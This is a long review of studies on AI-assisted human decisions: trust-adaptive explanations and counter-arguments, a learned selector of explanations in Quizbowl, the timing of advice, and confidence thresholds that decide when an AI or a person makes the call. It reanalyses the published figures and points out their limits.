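When users' trust was low, supporting explanations cut underreliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%, depending on the task and the version of the AI. When trust was high, counter-arguments cut overreliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%.

Srinivasan and Thomason don't state whether these are relative changes or percentage points, and their other figures are consistent with both. If doctors start out rejecting 68% of correct diagnoses, a relative reduction of 31% would leave them rejecting 47%, while a reduction of 31 percentage points would leave them rejecting 37%.

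More importantly, the figures cover only problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and the person's trust was low or high at the time. A side test confirms that even the accuracy figures leave out cases where the two agreed. The test checked whether asking for trust ratings changes how people behave, and found little difference. People who gave ratings had a final accuracy of 61.9% on the science questions, lower than the 67% that people got alone. This would be strange if the 61.9% covered all questions, but it makes sense for disagreements, which are harder on average.

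The researchers don't state the accuracy gain over the whole session in their text, but it can be roughly estimated for the science questions. If people are right 67% of the time, the AI is right 71% of the time, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 43% of questions. If a quarter of those disagreements happen at low trust, and supporting explanations raise accuracy there by 10 to 19 points, accuracy over the session rises by 1.1 to 2.0 points. The true share of low-trust disagreements could be larger or smaller. For counter-arguments, the researchers report a smaller improvement over all disagreements than at high trust, but still an improvement in almost every case.

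This calculation also assumes that explanations don't lower accuracy when the person and the AI already agree. Under the same assumptions, their shared answer is right 83% of the time. If a counter-argument made 5% of people abandon a shared answer, whether or not it was right, accuracy on those questions would fall by 3.3 points. The published measures can't detect such a loss.

### Constant counter-arguments and forced pauses

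Another group saw a counter-argument on every problem. At moments of high trust, its members saw the same kind of screen as the adaptive group but benefited less. With the overconfident AI, they did worse than people who never saw counter-arguments. The researchers suggest that people look less closely at a counter-argument that always appears. If so, choosing the right display for each item also helps by keeping counter-arguments unusual enough to notice. The 2021 experiment gave little sign of such an effect.

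Another possible reason for the difference is that counter-arguments on earlier problems affected who still reported high trust later, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people. Comparisons with the group that got no explanations have the same problem, but less severely, because both that group and the adaptive group see the same screens until a person's trust first crosses a threshold. Comparing only those first crossings would be cleaner, but it would leave far fewer decisions to analyze.

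Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down without giving them any new information. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was "thinking" and waited ten seconds for its answer. This was not very effective, perhaps because a delay gives skeptical people no new reason to accept the answer. When trust was high, people saw the answer with a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced mistakes and raised accuracy. Some of the benefit of counter-arguments may therefore come simply from making trusting people stop and think.

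### What the explanations may have given away

The counter-arguments also seem to have made people accept more correct advice, although that is not their purpose. The researchers' measure of total inappropriate reliance is apparently the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. At high trust it fell by 19–36%, more than overreliance did, so underreliance must also have fallen in at least some settings, whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points.

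One published example suggests how this could happen. The AI correctly answers "strong polarity" when asked which property of water makes it a good solvent for salts. The counter-argument begins with the claim that polarity is the primary reason, then adds that a low pH could help with certain salts. Reading this would make most readers more confident in the right answer.

GPT-4o could probably answer most of these school science questions correctly, while the simulated AI was wrong 29% of the time by design. When asked to argue for a wrong answer, a model may write a weaker argument if it can identify the right one. If so, the explanations may have helped readers tell right advice from wrong in a way that an assistant explaining its own mistakes couldn't.

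### The test with a real language model

A final experiment avoided this problem by using the same model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, for both the advice and the explanations. For each science question, the model wrote ten arguments, each ending in an answer. The most common answer became its recommendation, and the share of arguments that reached that answer became its confidence. When trust was low, people also saw one of the arguments for the recommended answer. When trust was high, they saw an argument for the other answer, if any of the ten had reached it.

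This rule depends on confidence as well as trust. If all ten lines of reasoning agree, the confidence is 100% and there is no counter-argument to show. Errors made at 100% confidence therefore reach even the most trusting users without a warning, as high-confidence errors do under a confidence threshold.

The experiment had 30 people in each group, and the results again cover only disagreements at low or high trust.

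| | No explanations | Trust-adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |

Underreliance at low trust fell by 20.7 points, a relative decrease of 32%, and accuracy rose by 9.4 points, a relative increase of 16%.

If total inappropriate reliance is the sum of the two error rates, subtracting it from 100% gives discrimination, which rose from 16.5 to 31.8 points on these decisions. A rule that only made people more or less skeptical of all advice would not normally produce this increase, which is the kind of improvement the 2021 experiment tested for.

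The estimate is less certain than it looks in the table. Each group made 900 decisions, but only some were disagreements at low or high trust. If there were 200 such decisions per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy would run from about zero to 19 points, and it would be wider after accounting for the similarity between decisions made by the same person. In the main experiments, most groups had fewer than ten people with at least three relevant decisions at low or high trust, so a few participants could have strongly influenced the results.

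### Why the result differs from 2021

| | Bansal and colleagues' adaptive rule | Trust-adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI's confidence below the median | User's trust below 5 or above 8 |
| Baseline | AI's answer and score | AI's answer and score |
| First answer before advice | No | Yes |
| Mistake the rule targets | Following wrong advice | Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice |
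| Role of trust | None in the rule | Rating after every problem |
| Accuracy measured on | All items | Disagreements at low or high trust |

The last row could explain much of the contrast. If people disagree with the AI on 43% of questions, as estimated above for the simulated AI, and half of those disagreements occur when trust is low or high, a gain of 9.4 points on these decisions would add only 2.0 points to overall accuracy. The 2021 experiment could reliably detect gains of about 2.2 points or more on beer reviews, so it might well have missed a gain this small.

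Whether low AI confidence or low user trust triggers the explanation may also matter. Items on which the AI has low confidence tend to be hard for people too, so a counter-argument often leaves them relying on their own judgment when it is no better than the AI's. Low trust can occur when the item is easy or the advice is confident and correct. The person then only has to accept a good answer, which is easier than finding one. Having users answer before they saw the advice may also have reduced anchoring.

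### Measuring trust outside an experiment

Asking people to rate their trust after every decision works in a study session of about 15 to 20 minutes, but a doctor would soon tire of it at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They used a regression model and four simple formulas based on things like the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. On new sessions, the estimates correlated with the reported ratings at 0.25 to 0.51.

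The estimates were no better at identifying when a rule should act. The best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that are real with the share of real moments that are flagged, was about 0.5 for both low and high trust. A detector would score 0.5 if it found half of the low-trust moments and raised one false alarm for every correct detection. A system relying on such a detector could easily show a persuasive explanation to someone who already trusts the AI too much.

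The formulas also depended on immediate feedback about whether the AI was correct. Without it, people still change their minds about an AI, but by comparing its answers with their own, which a system can't easily check.

### A selector that learns from each question

A designer can also let a program learn which explanations help, rather than fixing a rule in advance. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) tested this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time. Each question has four or five clues, ordered from most obscure to easiest. A player can interrupt at any point but gets only one attempt. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so the player has to judge both what the answer is and when to trust it.

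An AI guesser suggested an answer and updated it after every four words. Players in every group could see this suggestion. The program, called the selector, decided which of the following to add:

- the guesser's top five answers with their confidence scores;
- four similar questions from its training data, as evidence;
- highlights on important words in the question;
- highlights on matching words in the evidence;
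- an "autopilot" signal, which turned the suggested answer red when the guesser's confidence was high enough to interrupt.

Some of these make sense only together, since highlighting evidence requires showing it. That left 20 possible combinations, including one with no explanation.

The selector chose a combination before each question and kept it until the end. To choose, it predicted the player's score under each combination from the guesser's confidence and how it was changing, how well the player had been doing, how much text the highlights covered, and a numerical representation of the question from the language model BERT. The selector's objective, called expected wins, gives more credit for early answers. A right answer is worth 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

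After each question, the selector compared its prediction with the player's result and adjusted. The difficulty is that it sees the result only for the combination it showed. If it always picks the current favorite, it may never find a better one, and every experiment with a weak combination costs the player points. Feng and Boyd-Graber used LinUCB, a standard method for this kind of problem. In its usual form, it picks the combination with the highest value of

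θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here x is the list of features for the question, the player and the combination, and θ holds the weights learned so far, so the first term is the predicted score. A records the features of past cases, and the second term is large when few of them were similar to the current one. The constant α sets how much the method favors unfamiliar combinations. After observing a score r, the method adds xxᵀ to A and r·x to a running total b, then recalculates θ as A⁻¹b.

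If we ignore all other features, the second term is roughly α/√n for a combination that the selector has tried n times. Suppose α is 0.2, question highlights have averaged 0.30 over 20 questions, and evidence has averaged 0.25 over two. The total is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 for highlights and 0.25 + 0.14 = 0.39 for evidence, so the selector tries evidence again. If evidence still averages 0.25 after 20 questions, its total drops to 0.29 and the selector returns to highlights.

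### How the selector did against fixed displays

Twenty crowd workers answered 60 questions each, and 20 Quizbowl enthusiasts played a live tournament of 144 questions. The alternatives were to show every explanation, only the autopilot signal, or a random combination for each question. Some crowd workers got no explanations. The researchers also calculated how the AI would have done by following the autopilot signal without a human.

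Players with the selector scored higher than any other human group in both experiments. Experts with the selector beat both the AI alone and the experts who saw every explanation. Crowd workers with the selector did about as well as the AI alone and only slightly better than the crowd workers who saw every explanation.

The gains appear only as curves, without exact figures or significance tests, and the groups were tiny. If the 20 crowd workers were divided evenly, each condition had four people, so one unusually good player could put a group ahead.

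The selector's lead over showing everything grew as players answered more questions, and Feng and Boyd-Graber connect this to what the selector was learning. But the curves show cumulative scores, so the lead would also grow if the selector had a small, constant advantage on every question, even if it had stopped learning after the first few.

With the experts, the selector first favored the list of alternative answers, but it later favored question highlights most and evidence second. The researchers had found the same ranking in an earlier study of fixed displays. The selector took about 60 questions to settle on this ranking, which is as long as a crowd worker's whole session and may be why the crowd workers gained less.

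The agreement with the earlier ranking suggests that the selector detected real differences between the displays, but it may not have adapted much. A program that had only found the best display on average would produce the same ranking. No group saw question highlights alone on every question, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of finding one good display and using only that. The selector group's advantage over the random group shows only that varying the displays was not enough to produce the same result.

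Confidence was among the selector's inputs, so it could have learned a threshold rule if one had helped. The researchers report how often the selector chose each explanation, but not how its choices varied with the guesser's confidence.

### Adapting to difficulty under time pressure

The Quizbowl score rewards both speed and accuracy, and many real decisions involve the same trade-off. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) reports pilot studies in which people prescribed medicine to sick aliens during a "medical shift" of 15 to 20 minutes. Each alien had its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. Accuracy here means the average score, with 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a suboptimal but acceptable one, and 0 for a wrong one.

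The researchers sometimes showed people the AI's recommendation and explanation with the question, and sometimes only after they had given a first answer, which they could then change. The explanation was an intermediate symptom that led to the recommended medicine. The AI picked the best medicine 60% of the time, a suboptimal one 30% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. The table compares each person's results with their own results without AI.

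| Questions | When advice appeared | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | With the question | −4 points | −11 seconds |
| Easy | After a first answer | +2 points | +8 seconds |
| Hard | With the question | +0.7 points | −12 seconds |
| Hard | After a first answer | +17 points | +9 seconds |

Early advice saved time and late advice helped people find their mistakes, mainly on hard questions. Swaroop and colleagues therefore suggest giving advice early on easy questions and late on hard ones. They didn't test this policy, but their figures allow an estimate of its effect over a 20-minute shift with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

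| Policy | Accuracy | Patients seen | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 17.6 | 14.1 |
| Always early | 78% | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Always late | 90% | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Early on easy, late on hard | 87% | 17.9 | 15.5 |

The adaptive policy keeps most of the gain in accuracy and takes no longer than working without AI. Always giving advice early has the highest total score because people get through more patients, but it also leads to the most bad prescriptions. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad prescription does compared with a longer wait, so a designer has to decide how to weigh these harms before any program can learn the best policy.

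The estimates are imprecise because each pilot had only 15 to 20 people. The 17-point gain has a standard error of 7 points, and the researchers report no significance tests. They also wrote the easy and hard questions themselves, whereas a working system would have to predict which questions people find hard.

Swaroop and colleagues count overreliance whenever a person's final answer matches a wrong or suboptimal recommendation, even if the advice didn't influence that answer. The rate was 48% with early advice and 14% with late advice. But nobody who gave a first answer switched to a worse recommendation, so the whole 14% must come from people who had already chosen the same medicine. Some of the matches in the 48% are probably coincidental too.

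Accuracy also fell toward the end of the session when people could see a timer. The researchers suspect that tired participants became less willing to think hard, and propose that an adaptive policy should take the time elapsed into account. (Without a timer, accuracy stayed level, but it was lower overall and people took longer, which is hard to explain and may be noise.)

Later work from the same group adapts assistance to the person rather than the question. According to Srinivasan and Thomason, a 2024 paper by Buçinca and colleagues adapts it to the user's need for cognition, while a 2025 paper by Swaroop and colleagues adapts it to how readily the user over-relies on AI, which it estimates with probe questions. The 2024 paper uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past decisions. Unlike the Quizbowl selector, this method doesn't have to try poor displays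 on people while it learns, but the records must already contain enough variety to compare the displays.

### What a learned policy needs and what it can use

To learn which display works, a program needs data on the item, the person's history, what was on the screen, and whether the final decision was right. For offline learning, the displays in the records should also have varied at random, or at least in a known way. If a hospital had shown explanations only on difficult cases, the explanations would look harmful simply because people make more mistakes on those cases.

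The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. Distinguishing a display with which users reach 80% accuracy from one with which they reach 75% takes about 1,100 decisions per display, by the same convention used to calculate the 2021 experiment's minimum detectable effect. With 20 combinations and 60 questions, a Quizbowl player would see each combination three times on average. LinUCB needs less data because it assumes that similar combinations have similar effects, but this helps only if the assumption is right. Pooling data across people also helps, but it makes the policy less personal.

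Each experience with a display can also change a person's trust, and therefore their next response, while the program is still learning about them. Srinivasan and Thomason object that a method by Bhatt and colleagues (2025), which learns personal support policies with a similar kind of algorithm, assumes that a person's response to a given display is stable. The Quizbowl selector partly accounts for such changes by including the player's running accuracy among its features.

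A learned policy can use differences that a confidence score leaves out. Suppose an AI has a well-calibrated confidence of 60% in one of two answers. One reader gets 80% of such items right alone, and another gets 50%. If each follows the AI instead, the first loses 20 points of accuracy and the second gains 10. A confidence threshold shows both readers the same counter-argument, although the second would do better with an explanation that supports the AI's answer. A learned policy could use past results to distinguish the two readers, and similar records to identify low-confidence items that people usually find easy.

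The program also has to learn from whether users' decisions were correct. A company might be tempted to train it on whether users accepted the advice, because that is known at once, while the correct answer may arrive weeks later or never. A policy trained on acceptance would favor the explanations that persuade people most, even when the AI is wrong. Even with training on correctness, it is unclear how much it helps to use information beyond the AI's confidence, because neither the trust experiments nor the Quizbowl study included a group whose explanations depended on that confidence alone.

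## Using confidence to decide who makes the decision

A confidence score can also determine who decides. The AI decides when its confidence is high, and a person decides when it is low. People then can't reject correct advice that comes with high confidence, and they spend their time on the cases where the AI performs worst.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide a fact-checking task between people and an AI. In the August 2026 version, they also estimate how the best division would change if the AI were much stronger.

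### Predicting a policy's accuracy from one curve

A designer could set the threshold for automation anywhere, and could show people the AI's exact estimate, a rounded one or none. Testing every combination would take too many experiments. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure a single curve, V(x), the rate at which people classify a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI estimate that it is true with probability x. An estimate of 20% means the AI is 80% confident the statement is false.

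If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision wherever that probability exceeds V(x). To predict the accuracy of a new policy, the designer works out how often people would see each estimate and averages V over those cases, using the AI's accuracy for the automated decisions. Economists call V a sufficient statistic because the designer can make this prediction without knowing anything else about how people think or how hard they try.

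The prediction is valid only if people's accuracy depends on the probability they see and on nothing else about the policy, such as the wording or the mix of cases behind the number. For example, people who see "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI's estimate was 70% every time, or 50% half the time and 90% the other half.

This condition fails if people have exactly the same information as the AI. When the AI's own estimate is 50%, they can only guess. But if the designer shows "50%" for a mixture of true and false statements that the AI always classifies correctly, they get them all right.

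The shape of the curve determines whether to show exact estimates. Showing 50% and 90% separately is better than showing 70% for both if the average of V(50%) and V(90%) is higher than V(70%). If the same is true for every mix of estimates, the curve is convex, and people should see the exact estimate for every case they decide.

### The fact-checking experiment

The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each was true, without internet access, and the researchers recalibrated its estimates. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy. After each statement, they were shown the right answer.

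In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's exact estimates. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73.3% of the time. People got 62% right when the AI's estimate was 50%, but they did worse than the AI alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, even though they could have copied its answer. The best point to switch from the person's answer to the AI's was therefore a confidence of about two thirds, well below the 89% at which Bansal and colleagues' rule added a counter-argument.

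Three published points on the curve are enough to do the calculation roughly. The table covers 100 statements, which the AI sorts into three groups. The group sizes are estimates based on the published averages.

| AI's average estimate | Statements | Right if people decide | Right if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 13 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 57% | 34 | 21.8 | 19.4 |
| 81% | 53 | 41.9 | 42.9 |

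If people make every decision, they get about 73.1 right. Letting the AI decide the first and last groups, where it is confident, raises this to 74.6. The gain is small because people get only about 1.5 fewer right than the AI in those groups.

The researchers used the full curve to predict the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants worked under all five, with eight statements per policy.

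| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything with exact estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with one of three rounded estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without its estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |

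For the two policies with automation, the measured figure combines people's answers on the statements left to them with the AI's expected accuracy on the rest.

The best policy beat people deciding everything with exact estimates by 2.6 percentage points and full automation by 1.6. It beat the same kind of policy without estimates by only 0.2 points, which was not significant (p = .44). Averaged over all statements, people spent about 20 seconds per statement under the best policy, compared with 45 when they decided everything with exact estimates. The policy without estimates took 16 seconds, partly because it automated slightly more cases.

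People got only about 64% of the uncertain statements right, so an explanation could have helped a lot. But a designer can't use the curve to predict how well one would work, because an explanation with new evidence could change people's accuracy at the same estimate. The designer would have to measure the curve again with explanations on the screen.

The largest prediction error was for people without estimates, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. The condition the method relies on was therefore not quite met, but the method still predicted accuracy better than the usual shortcut of assuming that people perform as they would without AI. For the lowest and highest of the three rounded estimates, that shortcut predicts 61% and 74% accuracy, but people scored 73% and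 78%.

### Less effort, but still too much self-confidence

People spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, about 40% less when its estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. People who saw the estimates spent about seven seconds less than people who didn't on statements the AI rated above 75%, but only one second less on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

Although people did less research, they followed confident advice too rarely and gave too much weight to their own conclusions. They were wrong about 16% of the statements they called definitely true and 29% of those they called definitely false. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Doing less research did little harm by itself. It made people's own information about 0.1 points less likely to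 point to the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely on statements the AI rated below 25%.

These participants were amateurs. An earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues found that radiologists distrusted the AI and were not overconfident, so experts might need a different policy.

If people underuse an AI's advice, a designer might try exaggerating the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the inflated numbers. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest estimates. The researchers did not test this on participants.

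They also calculated that the best display for getting people to agree with the AI has just two messages, one for estimates up to about 52% and one for higher estimates. The best display for accuracy shows every estimate exactly, so a designer who measured success by agreement would choose a display that is worse for accuracy.

### What people do when the AI steps back

People may behave differently when they know that an AI has passed a case to them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on these photographs because its score fell in an uncertain range. Participants were more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but weren't told its prediction.

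The prediction didn't help because the researchers chose photographs that balanced right and wrong predictions of both kinds, so a prediction of "animal" was right only half the time. In the fact-checking experiment, the estimates stayed calibrated on the uncertain statements, and showing them did no harm.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. On decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to do harm, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the prediction. Replacing the prediction with a message that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then failed to give needed treatments significantly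 more often than they did without AI.

The participants had all confirmed beforehand that when the AI deferred, it could have predicted either that the patient had the condition or that they didn't. Some may still have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one. Hiding only predictions below a confidence threshold would have left the high-confidence errors visible.

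### Bringing in the AI after the person

Another way to divide the work is to let the person start and bring in the AI only when they want it or disagree with it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 2026) tested this in three experiments in which participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically on half the pairs and had to request it on the other half. They requested it 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Having to request the answer lowered the odds of a correct decision by 13% when the AI was right and raised them by about 40% when it was wrong, though the increase was not significant.

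In the second, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. When the AI was right, their odds of deciding correctly were 30% lower on pairs where they requested the score than when it appeared automatically. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people requested the score when they already doubted the answer.

The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they answered alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They rejected 84% of the wrong advice they saw, but also 41% of the right advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed, selective advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

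The 41% figure overstates the loss, because people in this condition saw correct advice only if they had first answered wrongly. The loss looks smaller when the count also includes pairs on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. The table is calculated from the published shares of decisions.

| | Advice shown with every pair | Advice shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
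| Final answer matched the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

By this count, people's final answers matched more of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones, the reverse of the trade-off that Kokje and colleagues describe. For most of the matching wrong answers, people had made the same mistake on their own and the AI never contradicted them, so the advice didn't cause the mistake. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The AI was wrong on only nine of the 120 pairs, so the middle row depends heavily on those particular faces.

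A rule that flags a decision only when the person and the AI disagree will miss cases where both make the same error, however confident the AI is. A rule based on the AI's confidence would at least flag those cases where the AI was unsure.

### Objections to automating confident decisions

When the AI decides alone, its high-confidence errors take effect without anyone checking them. Of the 100 statements above, the AI would decide 66 and get about 13 wrong. But if people decided the same 66 after seeing the AI's estimates, they would get between 14 and 15 wrong, because they would add slightly more errors of their own than they caught.

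This comparison assumes that the AI is calibrated and that all mistakes are equally serious. If the AI becomes overconfident on new kinds of cases, the problem could go unnoticed under full automation because nobody checks its answers. A designer could reduce this risk by sending a random sample of confident cases to people who don't see the AI's answer. If some mistakes are much worse than others, the designer can measure the harm from wrong decisions instead of the error rate, which may change the threshold or rule out automation.

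A person must make some decisions, either because the law requires it or because the people affected are owed someone who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a society may prefer human decisions even in fact-checking. In that case, their results support showing the AI's estimates, which raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Three rounded estimates worked as well as exact ones.

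The usual reply is that requiring a person adds little protection if that person rubber-stamps confident advice. Someone who approves every recommendation makes the same mistakes as the AI and takes longer. The drop in effort under confident advice makes this worry realistic, but the fact-checkers overruled the AI too often to be rubber-stamping it. They lowered accuracy on confident cases because they rejected too much correct advice. Human review improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and a person's sign-off doesn't show that it did.

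A stronger AI makes this harder to achieve. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, using web search and the human curve from 2024.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with its estimates | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimates | 86.7% |

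People would still decide 13.9% of the statements under the best policy, but most of these are near the threshold, where people and the AI do about equally well. The forecast assumes that people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. Sol is probably more accurate than its score indicates, since the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors that the researchers checked.
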